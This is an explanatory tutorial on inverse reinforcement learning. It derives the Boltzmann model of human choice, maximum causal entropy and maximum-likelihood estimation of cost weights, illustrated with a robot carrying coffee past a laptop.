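# Inferring cost functions from human demonstrations with the Boltzmann model and maximum likelihood

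## Inferring a cost function from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what a person was trying to achieve from a record of their behaviour. A person drives a car, or guides a robot's arm through a task, and an algorithm looks for an objective that would account for their choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the objective and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Control engineers study a closely related problem called inverse optimal control.

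Researchers infer cost functions from demonstrations because people can often do a task well without being able to write down what doing it well involves. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, in which a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb, pedestrian safety and a slight preference for one lane over another. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could put numbers on those trade-offs. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust the numbers by hand until the machine behaves acceptably. A demonstration takes two minutes and does not require anyone to choose the numbers.

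### Trajectories, features and costs

Researchers in this field usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the joint angles of a robot arm and the positions of the objects around it. An *action* is what the robot or person does in a state. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. A *trajectory*, written τ, is a sequence of states and actions. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person performs, or guides the robot through, to show how the task should be done.

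A *cost function* scores trajectories, lower being better. (Many papers work with reward, which is the same quantity with its sign reversed.) The usual form is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measured properties of the trajectory such as its length:

c_θ(τ) = θ·f(τ) = θ₁f₁(τ) + θ₂f₂(τ) + … + θ_k f_k(τ)

The designer chooses the features f, and the weights θ are unknown. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that the linear form can represent any reward function if every state-action pair has its own feature. This requires learning a separate weight for every pair.

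In our running example, a robot arm has to carry a mug of coffee past a laptop along one of three paths. Each path has two features, its length and its closeness to the laptop, where a closeness of 0 means well clear. The cost of a path is its length plus θ times its closeness. The only unknown is θ, which determines how much extra length is worth accepting to keep the coffee away from the laptop.

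| Path | Length | Closeness | Cost at θ = 0.5 | Cost at θ = 1.5 | Cost at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Middle | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Wide | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The near path has the lowest cost at θ = 0.5, the middle path at 1.5 and the wide path at 3. The person demonstrates the middle path. Real versions of the task have far more features. Course slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe an arm that must hold a cup upright and keep it from passing above electronics. That task has about 95 yes-or-no features for distances to objects, the orientation of the hand and the direction of approach.

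### Costs compared with copied actions

A more direct way to use a demonstration is to copy it, either by replaying the person's trajectory or by training a classifier to predict the person's action from the current state. Replaying works when nothing changes between the demonstration and the robot's turn, but Abbeel and Ng observed that traffic on a highway is different every time.

The classifier also has a subtler weakness, which is that it can predict most steps correctly and still produce poor routes. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, found this when they taught a route planner for outdoor robots from example paths across laser-scanned terrain. They trained a classifier to predict which neighbouring map cell the path would enter next. It was right between 70 and 85 per cent of the time, but its routes still matched the examples poorly. If errors were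 independent, a classifier with 85 per cent accuracy would get through ten steps without a mistake only about one time in five, and a mistake can leave the robot somewhere the demonstrator never went. When Ratliff and colleagues instead learned a cost for each kind of terrain and used a standard planner to find the lowest-cost route, the planner kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass in regions not used in training. The comparison was not perfectly even, because they found it hard to devise good features for the classifier.

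Abbeel and Ng had found a similar gap in simulation. On a 128-by-128 grid, a learner that inferred a reward came close to the expert's performance after far fewer demonstrations than three simpler methods that copied actions. The set-up favoured the reward learner, though, because the true reward was exactly a weighted sum of features it already had.

The general argument is that a cost function transfers to new conditions better than a policy does. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a change in how noisy the effects of actions are. A policy suited to the old noise may be useless under the new noise, but the preferences behind it still hold, so the robot can use them to plan again.

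Planning again has a drawback, however, because a planner searches for the trajectory with the lowest *estimated* cost and so tends to favour trajectories whose cost is underestimated. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) warns of this problem with learned dynamics models, where an optimiser seeks out plans that look good only because the model is wrong. The same reasoning applies to learned costs. Optimising an inferred cost may produce behaviour that no demonstrator would have produced, whereas copying actions reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour with some errors.

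### The inverse problem has too many solutions

Suppose, to begin with, that the person acts perfectly. The inverse problem is then to find weights θ under which no available trajectory costs less than the demonstrated one:

θ·f(τ_demo) ≤ θ·f(τ) for every available τ

Setting every weight to zero satisfies this, because every trajectory then has zero cost and the demonstration is optimal, along with everything else the person might have done. The problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not single out one answer, and the most easily found answer is worthless. More data do not fix this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), who credit the observation to Stuart Russell in 1998, note that the reward remains undetermined even for a learner with perfect information about the optimal behaviour.

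The mug example rules out the all-zero cost by construction, because the weight on length is fixed at 1. Fixing it also settles the scale, which would otherwise be free: doubling every weight doubles every cost and leaves the order of the paths alone. Even so, the demonstration does not determine θ. For the middle path to cost no more than the near path,

1.5 + 0.4θ ≤ 1.0 + θ, so θ ≥ 0.83,

and for it to cost no more than the wide path,

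1.5 + 0.4θ ≤ 2.5, so θ ≤ 2.5.

Any value from 0.83 to 2.5 will do. If the person repeated the middle path a hundred times, the range would stay the same, because each repetition yields the same two inequalities.

This hardly matters in the kitchen where the person gave the demonstration, since every value inside the range sends the robot along the middle path, but it matters when the robot moves to another kitchen. Suppose the second kitchen has two routes, a direct one with length 1.0 and closeness 0.8 and a detour with length 2.0 and closeness 0.2. The two routes have the same cost at θ = 1.67. A robot that settled on θ = 1 takes the direct route and one that settled on θ = 2 takes the detour, even though both values fit the original demonstration perfectly.

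### Early ways of choosing among the solutions

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, presented the first algorithms for the problem. They described all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, then proposed choosing the one that creates the largest gap between the observed policy and worse alternatives. This gap could grow without limit if the rewards did, so the objective, as presented in lecture slides from Brown University (2024), caps the size of the rewards and includes a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in most states. The result is a linear programme, which can be solved efficiently. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, return to this formulation. They argue that most later methods lead to nonconvex problems, which is a drawback when robustness and reproducibility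 are critical.

The same idea gives θ = 1.5 for the three paths. At that value, the middle path costs 2.1 and the other two cost 2.5 each, and no other θ gives a wider gap between the middle path and its nearest rival. This is a sensible way to break the tie, but the choice of 1.5 over 1.0 comes entirely from the rule, not from anything the person did.

Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the true weights and aimed at performance instead. If the cost is linear in the features, two policies with the same average features have the same average cost, whatever the weights are. For a policy whose average features μ lie within a distance ε of the expert's average μ_E,

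|θ·μ − θ·μ_E| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

as long as the weight vector has length at most 1. So the learner only has to match features. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats, until the margin falls below ε. The number of demonstrations that their guarantee calls for grows with the number of features and does not depend on the number of states.

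In a driving simulator, the algorithm reproduced five styles, some of them deliberately bad, from two minutes of demonstration each. One style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars, but the weights that produced a good imitation of it penalised the right lane nearly twice as heavily as the left, a distinction absent from the style's description. Abbeel and Ng stated explicitly that their theory gives no guarantee about the weights. That may be acceptable for a robot that will face only the task it was shown, but it is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know what the person cares about.

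Maximum margin planning, the method of Ratliff and colleagues, asks for more than a tie. The demonstrated path has to beat each alternative by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is:

θ·f(τ_demo) ≤ θ·f(τ) − L(τ) + ζ

L(τ) is a loss that the designer chooses, such as the number of map cells on τ that the teacher did not visit. The slack variable ζ allows for violations, and the algorithm looks for small weights that need little slack. The all-zero cost now needs slack, since it gives no path a margin over any other. In one test, the planner learned to follow roads from a single example path over a satellite image, and to hide among trees from a different example. In both cases it did so on a part of the map that it had not trained on.

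### When no cost makes the demonstration optimal

Inference is easiest when some cost makes the demonstration the best available option, but people are often less precise than that. Suppose the person means to take the middle path but wobbles, tracing a path with length 1.6 and closeness 0.5. This path is both longer than the middle path and closer to the laptop, and no value of θ makes it optimal. Letting the weight on length vary would not help either, because the wobbly path lies strictly inside the triangle that the other three paths form in the plane of the two features. A linear cost can reach its minimum at such a point only if both weights are zero, which makes every path equally good and so reveals nothing about the person's preferences.

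A margin method still returns an estimate because it allows slack. The rule that gave a weight of 1.5 for the clean demonstration now gives 0.83, the weight at which the wobbly path comes closest to being optimal. At 0.83 the near path ties with the middle one, so after a slight tremor in the demonstration, the robot could just as well carry the coffee right beside the laptop. The scaled margin of Ratliff and colleagues can fix this case. With a loss of 0.5 on the near and wide paths and none on the middle one, the weight that needs the least slack is 1.5 again. But the fix depends on the loss the designer picked, and the demonstration does not determine which loss is right.

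*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) makes this its main objection to margin methods, and adds that the problem also arises when the planner represents only part of what the person was responding to. It considers feature matching little better, because there are many ways to match the features of imperfect behaviour. For example, a robot could match the wobbly path's features by taking that path every time. It could also take the near path 35 per cent of the time, the middle path 37.5 per cent and the wide path 27.5 per cent, which gives the same average length and closeness. Feature matching does not decide between a robot that always takes the wobbly path and one that passes right by the laptop on about a third of its trips.

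Their own data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held back from training, they compared how much of the real route each method predicted. Choosing the fastest route got 72.4 per cent of the distance right, maximum margin planning 75.3 per cent, and their probabilistic method 78.8 per cent. The differences are modest. The probabilistic method also gave the probability of a given route, which maximum margin planning could not do.

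A demonstration therefore doesn't have to be optimal, only more probable under some costs than under others. A wobble, which would contradict an assumption of optimality, is now just unlikely. The method starts with a model of choice, which gives every available trajectory a probability that falls exponentially with its cost. This model determines the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed demonstrations as a function of θ. The likelihood contains a normaliser, the partition function, which sums a term for every trajectory the person could have taken. There are three terms in the mug example, but more than anyone could list for a real arm. The estimate is the θ that maximises the likelihood, usually with the normaliser estimated from samples.

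## The Boltzmann model of human choice

In symbols, the exponential model of choice, usually called the Boltzmann model, is

p(τ) = exp(−β c(τ)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(−β c(τ′)) over every available trajectory τ′

Dividing by the partition function Z makes the probabilities add to one. When the trajectories form a continuum, as an arm's motions do, Z is an integral and p(τ) is a probability density. The *rationality coefficient* β determines how strongly the person favours low-cost trajectories. The model takes its name from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system at a given temperature is in a state with a given energy.

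In the mug example at θ = 1.5, the near and wide paths cost 2.5 each and the middle path costs 2.1. The model then gives these probabilities:

| β | Near | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 28.6% | 42.7% | 28.6% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 96.5% | 1.8% |

At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the model approaches a person who always chooses the lowest-cost path. The probabilities depend only on differences in cost, so adding the same amount to all three costs doesn't change them. The middle path costs 0.4 less than either of the others, which makes it exp(0.4β) times as likely as each. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the units of cost, because doubling every cost and halving β gives the same probabilities. Many papers therefore set β to 1 and let the size of the cost weights determine how random the choices are.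 In the mug example the weight on length is fixed at 1, so β remains a separate parameter.

No path has a probability of zero. If the wobbly path from the previous section is a fourth option, its probability is 25 per cent at θ = 1.5 and β = 1.

Even a person with a high β may rarely pick the best option if there are many alternatives. If a thousand paths each cost 2.5 and one costs 2.1, a person with β = 5 takes the lowest-cost path less than 1 per cent of the time.

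Psychologists, econometricians and machine-learning researchers each arrived at this formula by a different argument, and the arguments make different claims about people.

### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. If someone takes the middle path one and a half times as often as the near path when those are the only two, they keep to that ratio when the wide path opens up. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, set out the steps that lead from this axiom to the model used in robotics. The axiom implies that every option has a positive desirability v, and that the person chooses it with probability

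P(option) = v(option) / Σ v(all options)

Assuming that desirability is an exponential function of reward gives what psychologists call the Luce–Shepard rule. Roboticists apply this rule to whole trajectories.

The exponential is an extra assumption, since a desirability of 1/c would also satisfy Luce's axiom. The middle path would then have a probability of 37 per cent, compared with 43 per cent under the exponential at β = 1. The exponential is the only continuous function that makes the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their costs. That is a substantial claim about how people choose. If cost is travel time, it means that ten extra minutes put a driver off equally whether the trip takes 15 minutes or half a day.

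Luce's axiom also concerns distinct options. Bobu and colleagues point out that an arm's motions vary continuously, which brings back an old objection to the axiom, that adding duplicates of an option changes the probabilities more than it should.

### Reasons that only the person can see

Econometricians assume that a person always chooses the best option but responds to some factors the observer cannot measure. The total appeal of a trajectory is −c(τ) + ε(τ), where ε(τ) stands for all of these unmeasured factors. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this approach to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on one-off choices, which Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987.

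The Boltzmann formula follows if each ε is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. With scale σ, the probability that a Gumbel draw falls below x is exp(−e^(−x/σ)). The person chooses τ if its total appeal comes to some value x and every other total falls below x. Adding up over all values of x gives

P(τ) = ∫ (1/σ) e^(−(x + c(τ))/σ) · exp(−Σ e^(−(x + c(τ′))/σ)) dx

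The sum runs over all the trajectories, τ included. Substituting t = e^(−x/σ) and writing Z for Σ e^(−c(τ′)/σ) turns this into

P(τ) = e^(−c(τ)/σ) ∫ e^(−tZ) dt = e^(−c(τ)/σ) / Z, with t running from 0 to infinity

This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/σ, so a larger β means that the hidden part of each path's appeal varies less. That part is a Gumbel draw with a standard deviation of about 1.28σ. At β = 1, the standard deviation is about three times the gap of 0.4 between the middle path and its rivals. At β = 5, it is 0.26, and the visible costs usually determine the choice.

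Econometricians chose the Gumbel distribution largely for convenience. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and say it is still used because it yields a formula, whereas normally distributed noise requires heavy computation. Assuming that the noise is independent across paths is also a strong assumption, because a chair near the laptop can make every path on that side less appealing.

Rawat and Rust also mention a related 2015 account by Matejka and McKay, in which people do not know exactly how good their options are and finding out is costly. If entropy measures the cost of information, a person who gathers only as much as is worthwhile again chooses with exponential probabilities. This result covers a single decision, and extending it to sequences of decisions would require tracking what the person has learned so far.

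### Maximum entropy

Many distributions over paths have the same average features. To choose among them, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) used a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes had proposed in 1957, which is to pick the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), measures how spread out it is. Any other choice would add preferences between paths that the facts do not support.

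Here the known facts are the average features of the demonstrations, written f̄. The problem is to maximise the entropy subject to Σ p(τ) = 1 and Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̄. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the first constraint and a vector of multipliers θ for the second, setting the derivative with respect to each p(τ) to zero gives

−log p(τ) − 1 − λ − θ·f(τ) = 0, and so p(τ) ∝ exp(−θ·f(τ))

The multipliers turn out to be the cost weights, with β absorbed into them.

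Among the distributions whose average features match those of the wobbly path, the one with the highest entropy assigns a probability of 26 per cent to the near path, 28 per cent to the middle path, 21 per cent to the wide path and 25 per cent to the wobbly path. These are the Boltzmann probabilities for a weight of 0.53 on length and 0.56 on closeness, or β = 0.53 and θ = 1.05 in the notation of the mug example.

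Maximum entropy is a rule for an observer who knows some averages and wants to assume as little else as possible, whereas Luce's axiom and Gumbel noise describe how people decide. The observer makes assumptions about people by choosing which averages to use. If the person also cares about how far they have to stretch and no feature records it, the distribution does not account for stretching.

The result is a distribution over trajectories for a single set of weights. Textbooks sometimes blur this. Gammelli and colleagues introduce the method as a search for "a distribution over reward functions", but the equations that follow define a distribution over trajectories and then find one best weight vector. The probabilities of the four paths express uncertainty about what the person will do next, given θ, but they don't show how far to trust the estimate of θ itself. Expressing uncertainty about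 θ requires a prior over cost functions and Bayes' rule, as in the Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007.

### Why the choice of derivation matters

Since the three derivations give the same probabilities, we cannot tell from a record of choices which of them is right. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues) lists several possible sources of variation in people's behaviour. The person may have information that the observer lacks, the decision process may be inherently random, or nature may add randomness to the outcomes.

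The robot should act differently under each of these possibilities. Suppose someone takes the wide path on 29 per cent of trips. If those trips are errors, a robot that always takes the middle path does better than the person. If the person took the wide path because a child was standing by the counter, the same robot takes the wrong path on those trips. Roboticists usually have the robot minimise the inferred cost, which in effect treats the variation as error, even though the econometric derivation of their formula assumes the person made none.

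### Choosing a route and choosing each turn

The formula so far describes a single choice among whole trajectories. Another common model applies the exponential to each action in turn:

P(a|s) = exp(Q*(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q*(s,a′)), summing over the actions a′ available in state s

Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Values are negative costs, so higher is better. We set β to 1 here and in the rest of this section. Ramachandran and Amir used this action-level model in their Bayesian method.

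Ziebart and colleagues used a small road map to show how the two models differ. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 share their first stretch of road and then split, while route 3 is separate from the start. The trajectory-level model gives each route a probability of 1/3. In the action-level model, a driver at A sees two roads with the same Q* and takes each half the time. A driver who takes the shared road then chooses evenly between routes 1 and 2 at the fork. Route 3 therefore has probability 1/2, and routes 1 and 2 have probability 1/4 each. The action-level probabilities also change for the return trip from B to A, although the roads and their costs are the same.

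Researchers who work on models for labelling text call this effect *label bias*. The action-level model divides probability only among the alternatives at each fork, so a route that passes few forks keeps more of its probability. This can make a worse route the most likely one. If routes 1 and 2 cost 1.0 each and route 3 costs 1.1, the action-level model gives route 3 a probability of 48 per cent and the two better routes 26 per cent each. The trajectory-level model gives route 3 31 per cent and the others 34 per cent each. Label bias is a serious problem when inferring preferences from how often drivers choose each route, because the estimates then reflect the layout of the roads as well as what drivers like.

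The action-level model is also inconsistent, because it treats the driver as noisy at the present fork but computes Q* as if they would choose perfectly at every later one. It may still describe some people better than the trajectory-level model does, such as a driver who decides at each junction without thinking of whole routes. The trajectory-level model predicts that two thirds of drivers will take the shared road merely because it leads to two routes, which is hard to believe if those routes differ by a single side street. On the Pittsburgh taxi trips, however, the trajectory-level model predicted routes slightly better than the action-level model.

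### When outcomes depend on chance

In the mug and road map examples, the person's actions fully determine the trajectory. In many other cases, events outside the person's control also affect it, such as a gripper slipping or a traffic light changing. The trajectory then reflects both the person's choices and these events, and the Boltzmann formula has to separate the two.

Ziebart and colleagues first tackled this in 2008 by imagining that all the chance outcomes are settled in advance. For any one set of outcomes, the environment is deterministic and the ordinary Boltzmann formula applies, so the full model averages the formula over all possible sets. That average is generally too expensive to compute. They replaced it with an approximation that weights each trajectory by the probability of its chance events:

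p(τ) ∝ exp(−c(τ)) · Π P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The approximation assumes that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every set of outcomes.

A simple gamble breaks both. Suppose a person can either accept a sure cost of 3 or take a gamble that costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. The gamble costs 5 on average, so a sensible person usually declines it. The 2008 approximation gives these weights:

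gamble: 0.5·e⁰ + 0.5·e^(−10) ≈ 0.500

sure cost: e^(−3) ≈ 0.050

The person gambles with probability 0.500/0.550, or about 91 per cent. The losing branch contributes almost nothing to the sum, so the probability would still be about 91 per cent if the cost of losing were 1,000 instead of 10.

The assumption of a constant partition function fails badly here, since Z is about 1.05 when the gamble would win and 0.05 when it would lose. But even the full average, which doesn't need this assumption, predicts that the person will gamble 48 per cent of the time, because it models someone who knows how the coin will land and gambles only when they will win.

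The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) attributes the optimism to a mistaken belief about control. Weighting whole trajectories by their reward changes the probabilities of chance events as well as those of actions, so the modelled person acts as if they could influence luck. In the gamble, the approximation implies that only about one gambler in 22,000 loses.

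The error carries over to the inferred costs. Suppose someone takes the gamble 12 per cent of the time. Under the 2008 approximation, a higher cost of losing cannot explain this caution, because the probability of gambling never falls below 91 per cent as long as winning costs 0 and the sure option costs 3. To fit the data, the learner would have to lower the cost of the sure option to about −1.3, and would wrongly infer that the person prefers the sure option to winning.

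The approximation remains in circulation. Gammelli and colleagues give it in their textbook as the formula for random environments, without the two assumptions.

### Maximum causal entropy and the soft Bellman equations

The remedy is to restrict each choice to what the person could have known when making it. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, did this by changing the entropy that the method maximises. The ordinary conditional probability of actions given states lets every action depend on the entire sequence of states, including those still to come. Their *causally conditioned* probability lets the action at time t depend only on the past and present:

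P(actions ‖ states) = Π P(a_t | s_1, …, s_t, a_1, …, a_{t−1})

The *causal entropy* is the average negative logarithm of this quantity. It measures the randomness in the person's choices but not in the environment. The method maximises it subject to matching the average features, and keeps the probabilities of chance events at their true values.

Leaving out the environment's randomness removes another distortion. Suppose two actions cost the same, but one of them sets off a coin flip with no consequences. Under causal entropy the two actions are equally likely, whereas a method that maximises the entropy of whole trajectories under the true dynamics would choose the coin flip two thirds of the time, because the flip adds entropy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, calls this "bonus entropy" and warns that it draws the learned policy towards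 unpredictable parts of the environment.

The solution is a set of recursive equations, which researchers call the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s,a) = −c(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over the next states s′

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), summing over the actions a

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Here c(s,a) is the cost of a single step, V(s) is the value of state s, and π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in that state. For a task with a fixed number of steps, a computer works backwards from the last step, where no future value remains. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares these equations with value iteration, the standard way of computing an optimal policy. Value iteration sets V(s) to the largest Q(s,a), and the soft version replaces that maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. This "soft maximum" exceeds the largest value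 by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

For the gamble, the state after a win has a value of 0 and the state after a loss a value of −10. The calculation runs as follows:

Q(gamble) = 0.5·0 + 0.5·(−10) = −5

Q(sure) = −3

V(start) = log(e^(−5) + e^(−3)) = −2.87

π(gamble) = e^(−5 + 2.87) ≈ 0.12

Under the soft Bellman equations, the person gambles about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent under the 2008 approximation. The difference comes entirely from the order of averaging and exponentiating. The soft Bellman equations average over chance before exponentiating, which gives the gamble a cost of 5. The 2008 approximation exponentiates first, so the gamble's cost is only −log(0.5·e⁰ + 0.5·e^(−10)) ≈ 0.69.

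A person who follows the soft Bellman equations is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average cost of the gamble matters to them. The equations do not fit someone who dreads the loss and gambles less than 12 per cent of the time, unless the cost of losing is raised to account for the dread.

When each action fully determines the next state, the soft Bellman equations recover the trajectory-level model. The probability of each step is then exp(−c(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)). Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory cancels every V except the one at the start, which leaves exp(−c(τ)) / exp(V(s_1)). So the partition function is the exponential of the starting state's soft value. On the road map, the soft value at the fork between routes 1 and 2 is log 2 higher than it would be with either route alone. This raises the probability of taking the shared road to 2/3, and the even split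 at the fork then gives each route a probability of 1/3.

For tasks that go on indefinitely, the equations need a discount factor, which makes later costs count for less. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) describes the discounted version. Bloem and Bambos proved in 2014 that repeated updating converges to a single solution for this version.

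Ziebart and colleagues also proved that, among all ways of predicting the person's actions from what has happened so far, the 2010 method has the smallest worst-case error, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual actions. The worst case covers all behaviour whose average features match those observed, so the guarantee does not require people to follow the Boltzmann model, but it does require the observed averages to be correct and the probabilities of chance events to be known.

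One experiment tested the method on a simulated helicopter. Five demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long, came from a good controller with noise added to its actions. The method learned a cost from these, and the best controller for that cost was scored on the true cost. This controller did at least as well as the noisy demonstrations and often better, while a controller based on maximum margin planning did poorly. The experiment supports the claim that the method can handle imperfect demonstrations. It provides little evidence about the treatment of chance, because the comparison did not include the 2008 approximation.

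### The same equations in econometrics

Econometricians had already derived the soft Bellman equations, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. In their version, the person sees a fresh Gumbel shock for every available action at every step and picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). Before the shocks arrive, the expected value of the best option is log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), for shocks with a mean of zero and a scale of 1. That is the soft maximum. Rawat and Rust describe the 2010 method as "nearly isomorphic" to these models. (Readers who move between the two literatures should note that econometricians usually write β for the discount factor and σ for the scale of the noise.)

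In the econometric version, a fork is worth more than either route beyond it because a driver who reaches the fork will learn something there, such as which road has a queue, and can then take the better one. If the two routes look equally good beforehand, the chance to choose later is worth log 2, or 0.69. In the entropy version, the same 0.69 is a bonus for behaving unpredictably, and Rawat and Rust question why anyone would care about the entropy of their own behaviour.

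The econometric version has its own weakness, because it assumes the shocks are independent from one step to the next. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that this assumption, too, is made mainly to keep the computation manageable. But people's hidden reasons tend to persist. Someone with a sore wrist finds every leftward movement awkward throughout a demonstration, while the model treats each avoided movement as separate evidence. After a hundred steps, it would attribute the effect of the sore wrist to the person's preferences.

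## Maximum-likelihood estimation of the cost

Maximum-likelihood estimation looks for the θ under which the Boltzmann model makes the demonstrations most probable. For n independent demonstrations τ₁, …, τ_n, the likelihood is the product of their probabilities. Taking the logarithm, changing the sign and dividing by n gives the loss to minimise, here with β = 1:

ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σ c_θ(τᵢ) + log Z(θ)

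The first term is the average cost of the demonstrations. Minimising it alone would make that cost as low as possible. In the mug example, the middle path costs 1.5 + 0.4θ, so θ would fall without limit. But lowering θ reduces the near path's cost even more, which raises Z. Minimising the second term therefore raises the cost of trajectories that are likely under the current model, including the demonstrated path. The loss is lowest where the gradients of the two terms cancel.

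### The gradient

For a linear cost, the derivative of the first term is the average of the demonstrated features, f̄. The derivative of the second is

∇ log Z = (1/Z) Σ −f(τ) exp(−c_θ(τ)) = −Σ p_θ(τ) f(τ) = −E_θ[f]

and so

∇ℓ(θ) = f̄ − E_θ[f]

The gradient is the demonstrated feature average minus the feature average under the model, E_θ[f]. If the model's paths pass closer to the laptop than the person's do, the gradient for closeness is negative, and gradient descent raises the weight on closeness. Ziebart and colleagues gave this gradient in 2008 with the signs reversed, because they maximised the log-likelihood of a reward. E_θ[f] is difficult to compute because, like Z, it involves every available trajectory.

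With a single demonstration of the middle path, f̄ = 0.4. Starting from θ = 0, each step of gradient descent adds a fixed multiple of E_θ[closeness] − 0.4 to θ. With a step size of 5, the first three steps go as follows:

| Step | θ | Near | Middle | Wide | Expected closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% | 0.679 |
| 1 | 1.396 | 30.3% | 42.4% | 27.3% | 0.473 |
| 2 | 1.759 | 24.8% | 43.2% | 32.1% | 0.420 |
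| 3 | 1.860 | 23.3% | 43.2% | 33.5% | 0.406 |
| Optimum | 1.905 | 22.7% | 43.2% | 34.1% | 0.400 |

This example is small enough to solve exactly. Expected closeness is P(near) + 0.4 P(middle), and setting it to 0.4 gives 0.6 P(near) = 0.4 P(wide). The near path must therefore be two thirds as likely as the wide one:

exp(−(1 + θ)) / exp(−2.5) = 2/3, so θ = 1.5 + log(3/2) ≈ 1.905

Maximising the likelihood selects one value from the range of 0.83 to 2.5 that perfect optimality allowed, but the evidence for it is weak. The middle path has a probability of 33 per cent at θ = 0 and 43 per cent at the best θ, so a single demonstration is only 1.3 times as likely at the best value as at zero.

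The estimate also depends on the assumed β. Keeping β in the calculation gives θ = 1.5 + 0.405/β, which approaches 1.5, the value from the widest-margin rule, as β grows. In the second kitchen, where the direct route and the detour tie at θ = 1.67, a robot that assumes β = 1 takes the detour. Given the same demonstration, a robot that assumes β = 5 estimates θ at 1.58 and takes the direct route.

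### Matched features and what they guarantee

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so the model's expected features equal the demonstrated averages. Abbeel and Ng proved that if the person's true cost is linear in the features, this match guarantees that trajectories drawn from the fitted model have the same average true cost as the demonstrations, even if the estimated weights are wrong.

The match extends only to features whose weights the learner adjusts. In the mug example the weight on length is fixed at 1, and the fitted model's average length is 1.73, compared with 1.5 for the demonstration. Its trajectories cost 0.23 more than the person's on average, whatever the true θ. (Freeing the second weight would not settle the matter, because one demonstration of the middle path would then send both weights to infinity.)

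The guarantee also covers a robot that samples its behaviour from the model. In this example, such a robot passes right beside the laptop on 23 per cent of trips. Robots usually take the lowest-cost trajectory instead. This often improves on a noisy demonstrator, but it changes the average features, so the costs are no longer guaranteed to be equal.

Averages also hide disagreement among demonstrators. Suppose half the people in a household take the near path and half take the wide one. Their average closeness is 0.5, the estimate is θ = 1.21, and the lowest-cost path at that value is the middle one, which nobody took. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, deal with this by fitting separate weights for several types of demonstrator. Their algorithm estimates the probability γᵢₖ that demonstration i came from type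 k, and then follows a weighted version of the same gradient for each type, written here for costs:

Σᵢ γᵢₖ (f(τᵢ) − E_k[f])

The algorithm alternates between the two steps. It was tested on 20 unlabelled trajectories in a small simulated grid, half from a simulated walker who preferred grass and half from one who preferred rocks. The algorithm also inferred which cells were forbidden, and it wrongly marked as forbidden some cells that neither walker had happened to visit. This can happen because deleting an alternative that nobody chose lowers Z and so raises the likelihood, whether or not it was really forbidden.

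### When the loss is convex

Differentiating the gradient once more gives the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian:

∇²ℓ(θ) = Cov_θ[f]

The Hessian of the loss is the covariance of the features under the model. A covariance matrix is positive semidefinite, so the loss is convex, and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. In the mug example, the Hessian is the variance of closeness, about 0.136 at the optimum.

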